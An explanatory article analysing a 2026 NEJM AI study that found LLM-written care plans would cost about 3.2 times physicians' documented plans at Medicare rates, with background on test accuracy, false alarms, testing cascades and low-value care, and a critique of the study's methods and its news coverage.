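# Do AI chatbots order more medical tests than doctors? The 2026 NEJM AI cost study and the evidence around it

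## Why can more medical testing be a problem?

In late October 2026, the journal *NEJM AI* published a study in which 24 AI systems wrote care plans for 200 real patient visits in the United States. The tests and referrals that the 20 general-purpose systems proposed would have cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for those in the treating physicians' notes.

A care plan here is the list of tests, referrals and medications that a clinician proposes after a visit. The researchers priced the plans at Medicare rates, which are what the US public insurance programme for older people pays for each service. Dvir Aran, the study's lead author, warned of "defensive medicine at scale" in Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). That worry makes sense only if extra tests can harm patients or at least fail to help them. Many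 people would guess that extra tests help, since a blood test costs little and might find something.

The systems in the study are large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that write answers to written requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Hospitals used AI well before LLMs, but for single jobs, such as raising sepsis alarms in intensive care or looking for signs of cancer in X-rays (*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making*, 2026). A doctor can give an LLM a summary of almost any case and ask what the patient might have or what to do next, and a patient can describe symptoms to the same chatbot at home. In early 2026, 16% of US adults reported asking a chatbot for health advice at least monthly (Ranji, *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*).

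### What a test result does to a probability

A diagnostic test result raises or lowers the probability that a patient has a disease, but it seldom gives a certain answer. The doctor first estimates a pre-test probability from the patient's symptoms and age and from how common the disease is. How much the result changes that estimate depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative).

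Take a disease that 1% of the people tested have, and a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 people the results come out like this:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Negative result | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 positive results, or about 15%, are true. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the test, because the healthy group is 99 times the size of the sick group. The 5% of healthy people who test positive therefore outnumber the 90% of sick people who do.

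The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of disease after a positive result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Here the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is again 15%. For patients whose symptoms already put them at 20%, the same test turns odds of 1 to 4 into 18 to 4, or an 82% chance of disease. How much a positive result reveals therefore depends on the patient's risk before the test, which matters a good deal when a chatbot proposes tests at visits where the physician ordered none.

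Doctors do not reliably do this calculation in their heads. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues found that family physicians put the probability of disease too high whatever the test result (*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 2024). A false alarm may therefore lead to more follow-up than it warrants.

### Why routine panels produce false alarms

Doctors often order blood tests as panels, groups of measurements that a laboratory makes together. The laboratory reports each value beside a reference interval and flags any value outside it. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) explains that laboratories set these intervals by testing a group of disease-free people, at least 120 under the usual guideline, and taking the middle 95% of the results. So 5% of healthy people fall outside the interval,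 half of them too high and half too low.

This is a small problem for a single measurement, but it grows as measurements are added. For n independent measurements, the chance that a healthy person has every value inside the interval is 0.95 to the power n. That is about 60% for ten measurements and 49% for fourteen, the number in the comprehensive metabolic panel, a very common American blood panel. If those fourteen were independent, about 51% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result.

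Real measurements are correlated, though, which lowers the 51% figure. For example, two liver enzymes tend to rise together, so the false alarms are concentrated in fewer people. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated healthy people taking two related iron tests. Independent tests would flag 9.75% of them at least once. The share was about 9.5% with a weak correlation (0.3) and about 7.8% with a strong one (0.8). The 51% is therefore best read as a ceiling, but weak correlations don't lower it much.

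Abnormal results are also common in ordinary practice. In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, primary care patients had an average of 9.9 tests each, and 64% had at least one abnormal result. Some of these patients were ill, so not all of the abnormal results were false alarms. But doctors had rated the probability of disease as low for 43% of the patients, and the most common reason for testing was to rule out disease.

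From the 1960s, American hospitals ran batteries of laboratory tests before surgery in the hope of catching disease before it caused symptoms. *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* recounts that the many false positives led to follow-up testing that doctors called "million dollar workups". Unnecessary testing before surgery has been hard to stop, and almost half of 69,070 cataract procedures in the US veterans' health system still came after at least one low-value test.

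### What follows an abnormal result

A testing cascade is the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that an unexpected result sets off. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* cites a survey in which almost all the US internists had seen cascades that brought the patient no meaningful benefit.

One of the best-measured cascades starts with the liver panel. Al Harthi, Whiting and Watson (2024), in *Liver function tests in patients with hypertension in primary care*, followed 30,000 UK patients with high blood pressure who had liver tests in 2015, which national guidelines do not recommend for that condition. At least one value was abnormal in 26.4% of them. Within a year, doctors diagnosed liver disease in 1.2% of the patients with an abnormal panel and 0.3% of those with a normal one. Among patients who did not develop liver disease, those with an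 abnormal panel (a false alarm) averaged 10.5 consultations over the next six months, against 8.6 for those with normal results. For every 1,000 people tested, that works out at 261 false alarms, 496 extra consultations, 26 extra referrals and 209 extra appointments for blood tests.

Some of those extra consultations might have happened anyway, because people with abnormal liver values may be less healthy in other ways. Doctors also underdiagnose liver disease, so some of the results counted as false alarms were probably correct. But the missed disease would often have been mild. Of the 155 diagnoses in the study, 126 were fatty liver, which in its early stage calls for changes in habits rather than urgent treatment.

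Watson, Salisbury and colleagues (2019), in *Added value and cascade effects of inflammatory marker tests*, found a similar pattern for blood tests that detect inflammation. Only 15% of raised results were in patients with an infection, an autoimmune condition or a cancer. This figure matches the worked example only by coincidence, because disease was much more common in these patients, at roughly 8%, and the tests were much less accurate. The researchers estimated 236 false positives and 710 extra GP appointments for every 1,000 people tested.

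American figures for other tests are smaller. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, studied 75,275 healthy people aged 66 and over who had a yearly Medicare check-up. In the next 90 days, they counted about 6 extra events, such as scans, procedures and visits, for every 100 people who had a routine heart tracing (ECG), and about 5 for every 100 who had a urine test. They found no increase after a routine thyroid test. Excluding hospital stays, follow-up added $9.62 per ECG to the test's own cost of $23.11.

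Low-value screening with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer is at the other end. *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare* (Kim and Fendrick, 2025) cites an earlier study that found each dollar spent on this testing led to another $6 of follow-up care. Follow-up varies so widely between tests that no single multiplier can convert a count of extra tests into a count of harms.

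### Low-value care and what it costs

Low-value care means tests or treatments whose expected benefit to the patient does not justify their harms and costs. Whether a service is low-value depends on the patient. A scan of the lower back, for example, is low-value for ordinary back pain but essential when the doctor suspects a tumour.

That makes it hard to count from billing records. *A Data Book* (2026), from MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, tracks 31 services. Some come from the lists of Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary care. Under strict definitions, doctors provided these services 36 times per 100 people in traditional Medicare in 2023, at a cost of $2.0 billion. Under looser definitions, they provided them 74 times per 100 people, at a cost of $5.9 billion. The count for back scans alone ranges from 3.8 to 13.9 per 100 people, depending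 on the definition.

The costs are also uneven. Even under the loose definitions, unneeded T3 thyroid tests cost $35 million, while spinal injections for back pain cost $1.3 billion. Most of the cost of cheap tests comes from the follow-up care they lead to, which MedPAC leaves out of its totals.

Kim and Fendrick used a longer list of 47 services, applied it to claims from 2018 to 2020, and scaled the result up to everyone in Medicare. Their estimate, which also excludes cascades, was $4.4 billion a year, including $800 million that patients paid themselves.

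The usual estimate for the whole country, covering all insurers and all kinds of low-value care, is far higher. *Adverse Events and Hospital-Acquired Conditions Associated With Potential Low-Value Care* reports it as $75.7 billion to $101.2 billion a year. The estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude and is based on publications from 2012 to 2019, but *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems*, published in December 2025, still quotes much the same range.

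Part of this spending is defensive medicine, care that clinicians order mainly to protect themselves from blame or lawsuits. In *Key Factors that Promote Low-Value Care*, experts from three countries named fear of malpractice suits as one driver of low-value care, along with payment systems, industry influence, medical education and a "more is better" culture. Fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation, because doctors in the US veterans' system have strong protection against suits, yet about 14% of veterans received at least one of 29 low-value services in 2018, according to the Lown Institute's *More than 1 in 10 veterans receive low-value care*. When Aran applies the term "defensive medicine" to chatbots, he is describing what their orders look like, since a chatbot has no lawsuit to fear.

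### The harm of too little testing

In the worked example, skipping the test avoids 495 false alarms but delays 90 diagnoses. Whether the test is worth doing depends on the disease and the follow-up. It looks worthwhile if the disease is a cancer that surgeons can cure early and a second blood test clears up most of the false alarms. It looks hard to justify if the follow-up is a biopsy and the disease would rarely have caused problems.

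*Managing laboratory test ordering* points out that not ordering a test the patient needs can lead to a missed diagnosis or leave a chronic disease unmonitored. *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare* describes health systems that provide too little effective care while providing plenty of care that has little or no value. A blanket cut in testing could easily remove tests that patients need.

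Ordering more tests also doesn't guarantee fewer missed diagnoses, and a normal result can falsely reassure a patient who ought to come back. In the inflammation study, slightly more than half of the patients who turned out to have a relevant disease had normal results. Watson and colleagues advise against using these tests to rule out disease.

Chatbots can also recommend too little care. Ranji describes an early 2026 experiment in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, then a new version of ChatGPT for health questions, and asked how urgently each patient needed care. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of seeking emergency care immediately.

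## How was the study done, and what did it find?

The *NEJM AI* paper is titled *Comparative cost of care recommended by large language models versus treating physicians*. Its lead author, Aran, is an associate professor at the Technion in Israel and a former postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert, a co-author, is a professor of health policy at Stanford. News coverage began around 26 October 2026, and Stanford Health Policy published a summary on 4 November. According to that summary, nobody had systematically measured the cost of the care that chatbots recommend.

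### From a visit note to a price

The researchers started with 200 notes from MTSamples, a public collection of notes by practising clinicians, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). The notes describe outpatient and emergency visits and leave out details that could identify the patient.

A visit note usually opens with the patient's complaint, history and examination findings, and closes with the doctor's assessment and plan. Each of the 24 AI systems received the opening information for the same 200 patients and wrote a plan for each, producing 4,800 AI plans. The researchers compared these with the plans the treating physicians had written in the same notes. Because the AI systems and the physicians dealt with the same patients, differences in how sick the patients were can't explain the gap between them.

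The AI plans and the physicians' plans were both written in ordinary prose, so the researchers used separate LLMs to turn them into lists of orders. It is hard to decide whether conditional advice, such as getting an MRI scan if the pain lasts another six weeks, counts as an order. That decision could affect the AI and physician totals differently, because doctors tend to write briefly. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a paper on how to grade medical AI, describes clinicians' notes as concise and prioritised rather than exhaustive. A chatbot that lists every possibility gives the extracting LLM more borderline items to count.

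The researchers then priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. They counted new medications but did not price them, as noted in *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site Hi-News.ru.

For example, suppose a patient has had headaches for two weeks. The physician recommends a painkiller and asks the patient to come back if the headaches continue. A chatbot recommends the same painkiller, plus a blood count ($8), a metabolic panel ($11) and a visit to a neurologist ($130). At these rounded prices, the chatbot's plan costs $149. The physician's plan costs nothing, because the painkiller counts as a new medication but has no price.

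For this patient there is no cost ratio, because it would mean dividing by zero. The study's cost ratio is instead the mean cost of the AI plans divided by the mean cost of the physicians' plans:

$314 / $97 ≈ 3.2

Visits with expensive care count for more in this kind of ratio than visits with cheap care, so the ratio does not mean that the AI plan cost about three times as much at a typical visit. The physician's plan may have cost more than the chatbot's at some visits, and at others, as in the invented case, the entire cost of the AI plan was extra.

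Using one price list for both sides also means the gap reflects what the plans contained, not where the patients lived or who insured them. But the prices cover only what a plan lists. A neurologist who sees the headache patient might order a brain scan, and an abnormal blood count might lead to more tests, but neither would be included in the $314 or the $97.

### The total cost

The care proposed by single general-purpose systems averaged from $209 to $599 per visit, depending on the system, or about 2.2 to 6.2 times the physicians' $97. Prompting the systems to keep costs down narrowed the gap but did not close it.

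The $599 system is well above the rest, but it has little effect on the overall result. The other 19 general-purpose systems average about $299, which is still 3.1 times the physicians' figure.

The most expensive system's recommendations cost 2.9 times as much as the cheapest system's for the same patients, close to the 3.2-fold difference between the average system and the physicians. If a hospital's doctors followed the advice, its choice between two chatbots could therefore affect costs almost as much as the choice between a chatbot and a doctor.

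The four systems in the study that were built for medicine were no more sparing than the general-purpose ones. The physician and health AI blogger Yesil (2026), in *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*, reports that the medical systems' plans cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the physicians', or roughly $262 to $340 per visit. The general-purpose average falls within that range. Because the study tested only four medical systems, it can't rule out that another is more sparing.

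Chance in the selection of visit notes could easily have changed the ratio of AI to physician costs, but it is very unlikely to have produced the whole difference. Two hundred visits is a modest sample for cost data, because a few expensive scans can shift the average. Testing multiple AI systems does not reduce this uncertainty, since all 24 ratios use the same physician average of $97 as their denominator. If the physicians in a different sample of 200 visits had ordered ten more scans at $400 each, while the AI plans stayed the same, the physicians' average would have risen by $20 to $117, and the ratio would have fallen from 3.2 to 2.7. Removing the gap entirely would have taken more than 100 extra $400 scans.

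### Tests, referrals and medications

The researchers priced only tests and referrals, and the AI systems' costs exceeded the physicians' by quite different factors in each. TechTarget gives the cost of diagnostic tests as $176 per visit for the AI systems and $71 for the physicians. The rest of each total should be all or nearly all referrals.

| Per visit | Physicians | General-purpose AI systems | Difference | Ratio |
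|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 | $105 | 2.5 |
| Remainder, mostly referrals | $26 | $138 | $111 | about 5 |
| Total priced care | $97 | $314 | $216 | 3.2 |
| New medications (number) | 0.59 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

The differences in dollars are the ones Yesil reports. Two of them are a dollar smaller than the rounded averages would give.

Tests and referrals contributed almost equally to the dollar gap between the AI systems' plans and the physicians' plans. The ratio of AI to physician spending was higher for referrals because the physicians made so few. Tests made up 73% of the cost of the physicians' plans but 56% of the cost of the AI plans. The AI systems' referrals alone, at $138, cost more than the physicians' tests and referrals combined.

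If each referral cost $130, which is within the range Medicare pays for a first visit to a specialist, the physicians would have referred about one patient in five, and the AI systems would have made about one referral per patient. The true numbers depend on the price the researchers used, but a difference this large would be noticeable in practice. Specialist appointments are often scarce, so a patient may wait weeks for one, whereas a laboratory can run another blood test the same day.

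The breakdown also affects how well the 3.2 ratio would apply to other patients. Private insurers usually pay more than Medicare, so the gap in dollars would be wider at their prices. If they paid twice as much for everything, for example, the ratio would stay at 3.2. If their prices exceeded Medicare's by a larger percentage for tests than for specialist visits, tests would make up more of both totals and the ratio would fall towards 2.5, while a larger percentage for specialist visits would raise it towards 5.

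New medications are the only category that the study counted but did not price. The AI systems recommended 1.14 new drugs per visit, or 228 over 200 visits, compared with 118 for the physicians. Pricing them would have required details that a short plan often lacks, such as the dose, the length of treatment and whether the pharmacy supplies a generic version. Including drugs would probably have widened the gap in dollars, because the AI systems recommended nearly twice as many. The ratio of AI to physician costs could have risen or fallen. It would barely change if each extra prescription were a cheap generic, but the cost of a few new brand-name drugs on either side could far exceed that of the blood tests.

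### The visits where physicians ordered no test

In 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%), the physician's documented plan contained no diagnostic test. Treating the notes as a random sample of such visits gives this share a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points.

TechTarget reports that the AI systems proposed tests in 45% to 79% of the 133 visits where the physician ordered none. That is about 60 visits for the system that did so least often and about 105 for the one that did so most often. Stanford Health Policy's summary describes these visits as the biggest driver of the gap and adds that "in those visits every AI system recommended testing". Given TechTarget's figures, this can't mean that every system recommended tests at every one of these visits.

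The tests that the systems proposed most often were much the same from patient to patient:

- a complete blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets
- a comprehensive metabolic panel, which covers blood sugar, salts, the kidneys and the liver
- haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c), which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months
- thyroid-stimulating hormone, which screens for an overactive or underactive thyroid
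- a lipid panel, which measures cholesterol and other blood fats.

Stanford calls this a "boilerplate panel". Doctors have good reasons to use each of the five tests, such as checking on diabetes or estimating the risk of heart disease, but together they are a general screen rather than a test for one suspected diagnosis. They are also prone to false alarms, since the blood count and the metabolic panel alone return more than twenty values.

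The panel can't account for most of the money, though. Medicare's laboratory fees for the five tests total only about $60, while the average system's tests cost $176 per visit. Even if the average system ordered all five for each of the 200 patients, roughly two-thirds of its cost must have come from other tests. Scans are the most likely explanation, because a single MRI can cost more than twenty blood counts. Although the most common extra tests were cheap blood tests, much of the extra cost probably came from a smaller number of expensive tests.

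The physicians' average of $71 per visit combines 133 visits where they ordered no tests with 67 visits where they spent about $212 each. If the AI systems had also spent $212 at each of those 67 visits, all of their extra spending on tests would have come from the other 133, at about $158 each. TechTarget reports that the added testing was concentrated in the visits where physicians ordered no tests, so this is probably close to what happened.

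Goldhaber-Fiebert told Stanford that AI advice would add substantial cost chiefly because the chatbots suggested tests at visits where the physicians had ordered none. That fits the testing figures well but seems too strong as an explanation of the whole $216 gap. Extra tests made up $105 of the gap, so testing at those visits explains slightly less than half of it, unless the chatbots' tests cost less than the physicians' at the other 67 visits. Referrals account for the rest. If the chatbots had suggested no tests where the physicians ordered none, and nothing else had changed, their plans would still have cost more than twice as much as the physicians'.

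### How the news reported it

Some of the coverage was accurate. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, applied the 3.2 figure to tests and referrals together, which is what the researchers measured. But many readers will have seen shortened versions of the result, which often changed its meaning.

The most common mistake was to apply the overall ratio to tests alone. The summary line of the Hi-News.ru article says AI proposes tests and examinations three times as expensive as doctors do, but the ratio for tests alone was 2.5. The article itself correctly gives the $314 as the cost of tests and consultations. Similarly, the closing list in Yesil's October article attributes the whole $216 to diagnostic orders, although the article earlier gives $105 as the figure for tests.

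All the ratios for tests are ratios of cost, so they don't establish that AI systems order three times as *many* tests. One scan can cost more than twenty blood tests, and a system could reach 2.5 times the cost by adding many cheap tests or a few expensive ones.

Other reports extended the finding from care plans to medical care in general. Pkhakadze (2026), in *AI recommends vastly more expensive treatment than physicians, analysis suggests*, wrote that AI recommended tests and treatment plans more than three times as expensive as those recommended by doctors. But the study's researchers did not price medications, which are the main treatment in many plans.

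The headline of Yesil (2026), *AI Care Plans Triple Routine Visit Costs*, has a different problem, because the $97 leaves out the doctor's own fee. Tests account for $71 of it, and the remaining $26 is less than Medicare pays for most office visits, so the fee can't be included. That fee would be the same whichever plan the patient followed. If it were $100, the totals would be $414 and $197, and the visit with AI advice would cost 2.1 times as much. The article also gives $314 as the average for all 24 systems, but it is the average for the 20 general-purpose ones. Including the four medical systems would make little difference, putting the average somewhere between $305 and $318.

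The Spanish medical newspaper Redacción Médica's *La incertidumbre que el algoritmo no puede manejar* (2026) reported that LLMs recommend approaches "up to" three times as expensive as those of physicians, but more than three times was the average, and the approaches recommended by the most expensive system cost about six times as much.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Recommend Triple the Medical Costs*, also attributed a motive to the algorithms, claiming that they order extra care "to mitigate liability". The researchers said only that AI-recommended care "parallels human defensive medicine". They compared the content and price of care plans, which can't show why a system added a test.

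Finally, no patient was treated using the AI plans. The $314 is what Medicare would pay for everything in the average AI plan, and the $97 is the same calculation for what physicians wrote down, which may differ from what their patients received. Hi-News.ru warns in the body of its article that these are calculated costs, not patients' bills, and that nobody can yet claim that AI triples the cost of treatment.

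## Were the extra tests unnecessary?

The cost gap doesn't show whether the extra tests were unnecessary, because the researchers compared written plans and followed no patients. When a chatbot proposed a blood count that the physician had not ordered, the researchers added about $8 to the AI total, but they couldn't know whether the count would have revealed anaemia, set off a false alarm or come back normal. The $216 gap is therefore a mixture of useful and useless care in unknown proportions.

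Commentators have interpreted the extra tests differently. Yesil warned that AI advice could flood health systems with "low-value lab panels and unnecessary specialty referrals", which assumes that the extra care had little value. Hi-News.ru pointed out that doctors sometimes order too few tests, so a chatbot's disagreement with a doctor doesn't prove that every extra test was unnecessary.

Comparing AI plans with ordinary practice is still useful. Yesil cites an argument from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that researchers should measure clinical AI against what doctors actually do rather than an abstract ideal. An insurer needs that comparison to predict spending. But a patient deciding whether to have a thyroid test needs to know whether the test is likely to help, and doctors' habits are only indirect evidence of that. A chatbot that copied all 200 physicians exactly would have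 had a cost ratio of 1.0, but it would also have repeated their mistakes. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that imitation alone cannot solve a patient's treatment problem.

### The researchers' guideline check

The researchers looked for signs that some of the extra care was justified. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth of the AI plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included tests or other orders that the physician had left out. In those plans, the AI system seems to have caught a failure to recommend care that the patient should have had.

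TechTarget gives the one-fifth figure as a share of plans, not of extra orders. If a chatbot adds five tests for a patient with diabetes, and guidelines call for only one of them, an overdue HbA1c, the whole plan still counts towards that figure. The share of extra orders that guidelines support could therefore be well below a fifth.

TechTarget does not report which guidelines the researchers used, or whether doctors or another LLM made the comparison. A lenient judge could find a guideline that supports almost any common blood test for some kind of patient, so the figure deserves only moderate confidence.

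The other four-fifths of the plans were not necessarily wasteful. Some may have followed guidelines without adding anything, because the physician had already ordered the right care. Others may have dealt with complaints that no guideline covers.

If the plans that passed had an average amount of extra care, and patients needed all of it, then a fifth of the $216 gap, or about $43 per visit, would be care that the physicians should have ordered. Adding it to their $97 gives $140, and the AI plans would still have cost 2.2 times as much. This rough estimate is generous to the AI systems because it counts all the extra care in those plans as needed, so the check probably explains only a small part of the gap.

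The tests the chatbots proposed most often have uneven support as screening tests. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a national panel on preventive care, recommends diabetes screening for overweight adults aged 35 to 70, and an HbA1c test can do that. It also recommends statins for some adults at high risk of heart disease, and doctors need a cholesterol result to estimate that risk. But it found too little evidence to recommend for or against thyroid screening in adults without symptoms, and it has no recommendation for routine blood counts or metabolic panels. The patients in the study had come to a doctor for a reason, though, and a thyroid test makes more sense for unexplained tiredness than for a sprained wrist.

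Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared chatbots' advice on preventive care with the task force's recommendations. Agreement varied but was markedly higher in newer models. Most deviations occurred because the chatbots avoided definitive statements, not because their advice was plainly wrong. In a care plan, avoiding definitive statements would produce more of the conditional advice that the extracting LLMs may have counted as orders.

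### The doctor's plan as a yardstick

The physicians had examined these patients, and at many of the 133 visits without a test, they probably deliberately chose not to order one. In this approach, called watchful waiting, doctors judge that a serious disease is unlikely, tell the patient what to look out for, and test later if the symptoms persist. If the physicians were right that disease was unlikely, most positive results from a chatbot's extra tests would have been false alarms. The researchers wrote that "the clinician who has seen the patient must ultimately decide what is ordered".

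However, waiting only postpones some costs. If a fifth of the patients whose physicians ordered no tests later came back and had tests costing $212, the average at visits where physicians did order tests, the physicians' total would rise by about $28 per visit and the ratio would fall from 3.2 to 2.5. The ratio would fall less if patients who followed the AI plans also came back for more tests.

The documented plan may also be incomplete. A doctor can order a blood test on a paper form or in a separate computer system and never mention it in the note. Each missing order understates the physicians' costs and raises the ratio. If the notes left out a third of the physicians' priced care, the true average would be about $145 and the ratio 2.2. The notes would have to leave out 69% of that care to close the gap entirely, which is hard to believe because their purpose is to record the visit.

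Earlier test results affect the ratio in the same way. A doctor who saw a normal cholesterol result last month has no reason to repeat the test, but a chatbot won't have that result unless it is in the note. Giving the chatbot access to the full medical record might eliminate this part of the gap.

The physicians' plans probably also included some waste. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of whether chatbots give in to patients who press for unnecessary care, cites an estimate that low-value care makes up 10–30% of health spending. If that range applied to the physicians' $97, $10 to $29 of it would have been unnecessary. Subtracting this waste and adding the $43 of omitted care from the earlier calculation puts the cost of appropriate care at roughly $111 to $130 per visit. The AI plans cost 2.4 to 2.8 times as much. These figures are very approximate, but they suggest that the physicians' overtesting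 and undertesting partly cancel out, and that the AI plans would still cost much more after correcting for both.

Physicians also disagree with one another about what a patient needs. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* describes a study of virtual urgent care in which experienced physicians rated recommendations from an AI system and from the treating doctors as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. In more than half of the analyzed cases where the AI system and the treating doctor had recommended different things, the reviewers' ratings were at least two categories apart. For example, one reviewer might call a recommendation optimal and another call it inadequate.

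Disagreement among doctors doesn't bias the cost ratio if the 200 visits include a fair mix of cautious and relaxed doctors. It does make any single visit a poor test, because when a chatbot orders a scan that the physician didn't, a second physician might well have ordered it too. But this disagreement can't easily explain why all 20 general-purpose systems cost more than the physicians' average, since ordinary differences between doctors should put some systems above that average and some below.

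### What a written case leaves out

Critics of medical AI research often object that a written case leaves out much of what a doctor sees. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* lists some of the missing signs, such as how patients breathe, their skin colour, how they hold their abdomen and whether they hesitate before answering. Worried relatives and a nurse who thinks something is wrong also provide information.

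Seampoint was writing about a different study, in which AI systems outperformed doctors at diagnosing emergency patients from their charts. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* says that only two physicians took part in that comparison, and neither was an emergency doctor. They read the charts of 76 patients whom the hospital later admitted, and listed likely diagnoses, which isn't really what emergency doctors do.

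The objection applies differently to the *NEJM AI* study. In the emergency study, the doctors and the AI systems both worked from text, which probably favored the AI systems because text is their natural medium. In the cost study, only the AI systems were limited to text, while the physicians had treated the patients in person. A doctor who watches a patient with stomach pain walk in, chat and climb easily onto the examination table may feel safe ordering nothing. A chatbot that reads "abdominal pain, mild tenderness" has less evidence that tests can be skipped, which probably raises the cost ratio.

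The notes may also have helped the AI systems, because they contained some of the doctor's reasoning along with the facts. A doctor who has decided that a headache is a migraine, for example, tends to record the findings that support a migraine and to mention that the alarming signs are absent. A patient typing symptoms into a chatbot at home would provide no such guidance, so the chatbot might order even more tests than it did in the study, although it could also ask the patient questions, which it can't do with a fixed note.

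Toma and Yusupov (2026) make a broader objection in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. They argue that because AI systems learn from whole populations, they can't provide the certainty that decisions about an individual patient often demand, so clinicians must also use their own judgement.

An AI system can't offer certainty, but neither can a blood test or a doctor who relies on experience with earlier patients. The physicians' advantage in the cost study was that they had more information about each patient. That advantage could shrink if an AI system received photographs, earlier results or answers to its own questions.

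### The notes in MTSamples

MTSamples, the source of the 200 notes, is a website that collects transcripts of doctors' dictation, mainly as reference material for transcriptionists. Various users supplied the notes, and the site does not certify their accuracy. Researchers use it largely because there are few alternatives. According to the text accompanying *medical-domain*, a copy of the collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, US privacy rules make medical data extremely hard to find.

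That copy holds 4,966 notes. Another, *dataset_mtsamples*, holds 4,999 notes that Tara Boyle scraped from the website, and anyone may use it without restriction. Because several free copies are online, the companies that built the 24 AI systems may well have trained them on the notes, including the physicians' plans. A system that had memorized a plan would tend to repeat it, which would bring its costs closer to the physicians' and lower the ratio. The true gap would then be wider than the study found. Memorization can't have had a strong effect, though, since even the most conservative system proposed tests at 45% of the visits where the physician had ordered none.

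The notes' age is a more serious problem. Boyle's copy doesn't record when each note was written, but one delivery note describes a birth in December 2008, and many of the others are probably of a similar age. Screening advice has changed a good deal since then. The American Diabetes Association began recommending HbA1c for diagnosing diabetes only in 2010, so a physician in 2008 had little reason to order it for a patient without known diabetes. In 2021, the task force lowered the starting age for colorectal cancer screening from 50 to 45. If a chatbot proposed a colonoscopy for a 47-year-old in one of these notes, it would be following current advice, but the study would count the colonoscopy as an extra cost compared with the physician's plan.

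Newer screening advice therefore pushes the ratio up. But the Choosing Wisely campaign began only in 2012, so older plans may include routine tests that doctors have since learned to avoid. Those tests would raise the physicians' costs and push the ratio down. The net effect is uncertain, but it would be fairly easy to estimate by having today's doctors write plans from the same 200 notes and pricing those plans the same way.

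People contributed notes that they considered good samples, so the collection isn't a random sample of American medicine either. The notes come from many specialties, which could especially distort the referral figures. If some of the 200 notes came from heart clinics, the physician had no reason to refer the patient to a cardiologist, but a chatbot that overlooked the setting might have done so, which would push the ratio up.

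The share of visits at which physicians order no tests matters even more. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate, that physicians and AI systems both spend $212 on tests at visits where physicians test, and that the AI systems spend $158 at the others. If physicians ordered no tests at half of the visits, rather than two-thirds, they would average $106 and the AI systems $185, and the ratio for tests would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7. The ratio could therefore be much smaller in an emergency department, where doctors test most of their patients, than in a family practice, even if the chatbot behaved the same way in both.

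More of the problems with the notes and the documented plans raise the ratio than lower it, so the ratio for American practice today is probably below 3.2. Even a fairly large correction leaves it around 2, so removing the difference would take several large corrections, all downward.

### How to separate useful orders from useless ones

The simplest improvement would be to judge each order rather than each plan. Researchers could mix the chatbot's and the physician's orders for a patient into one list, remove any sign of who proposed what, and ask several doctors which orders the patient needed. The share of the chatbot's extra orders that the doctors approved would give a direct estimate of how much of the $216 was worthwhile. The review would also reveal useful tests that the physician ordered and the chatbot missed, which a comparison of total costs can hide.

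It matters that reviewers don't know whether an order came from an AI or a doctor, because they may favour one side. According to Sensible Medicine, reviewers in the urgent care study knew which recommendations came from the AI system, and eight of the authors worked for K Health, the study's sponsor. Those reviewers disagreed so often that researchers would need more than two reviewers for each order. Researchers would also have to publish the level of agreement, since one reviewer's judgment that an order was unnecessary means little if the next would have reversed it.

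Reviewers who work from notes still can't see the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem in a trial at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which ones the LLM had influenced. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions so that they didn't rely on opinion alone. Academic physicians separately reviewed some of the notes, so their judgments can be compared with those of the physicians who saw the patients.

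The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients after the LLM's feedback, and they were highly satisfied with its recommendations. The independent assessments and laboratory results matter because neither finding establishes that the patients were better off.

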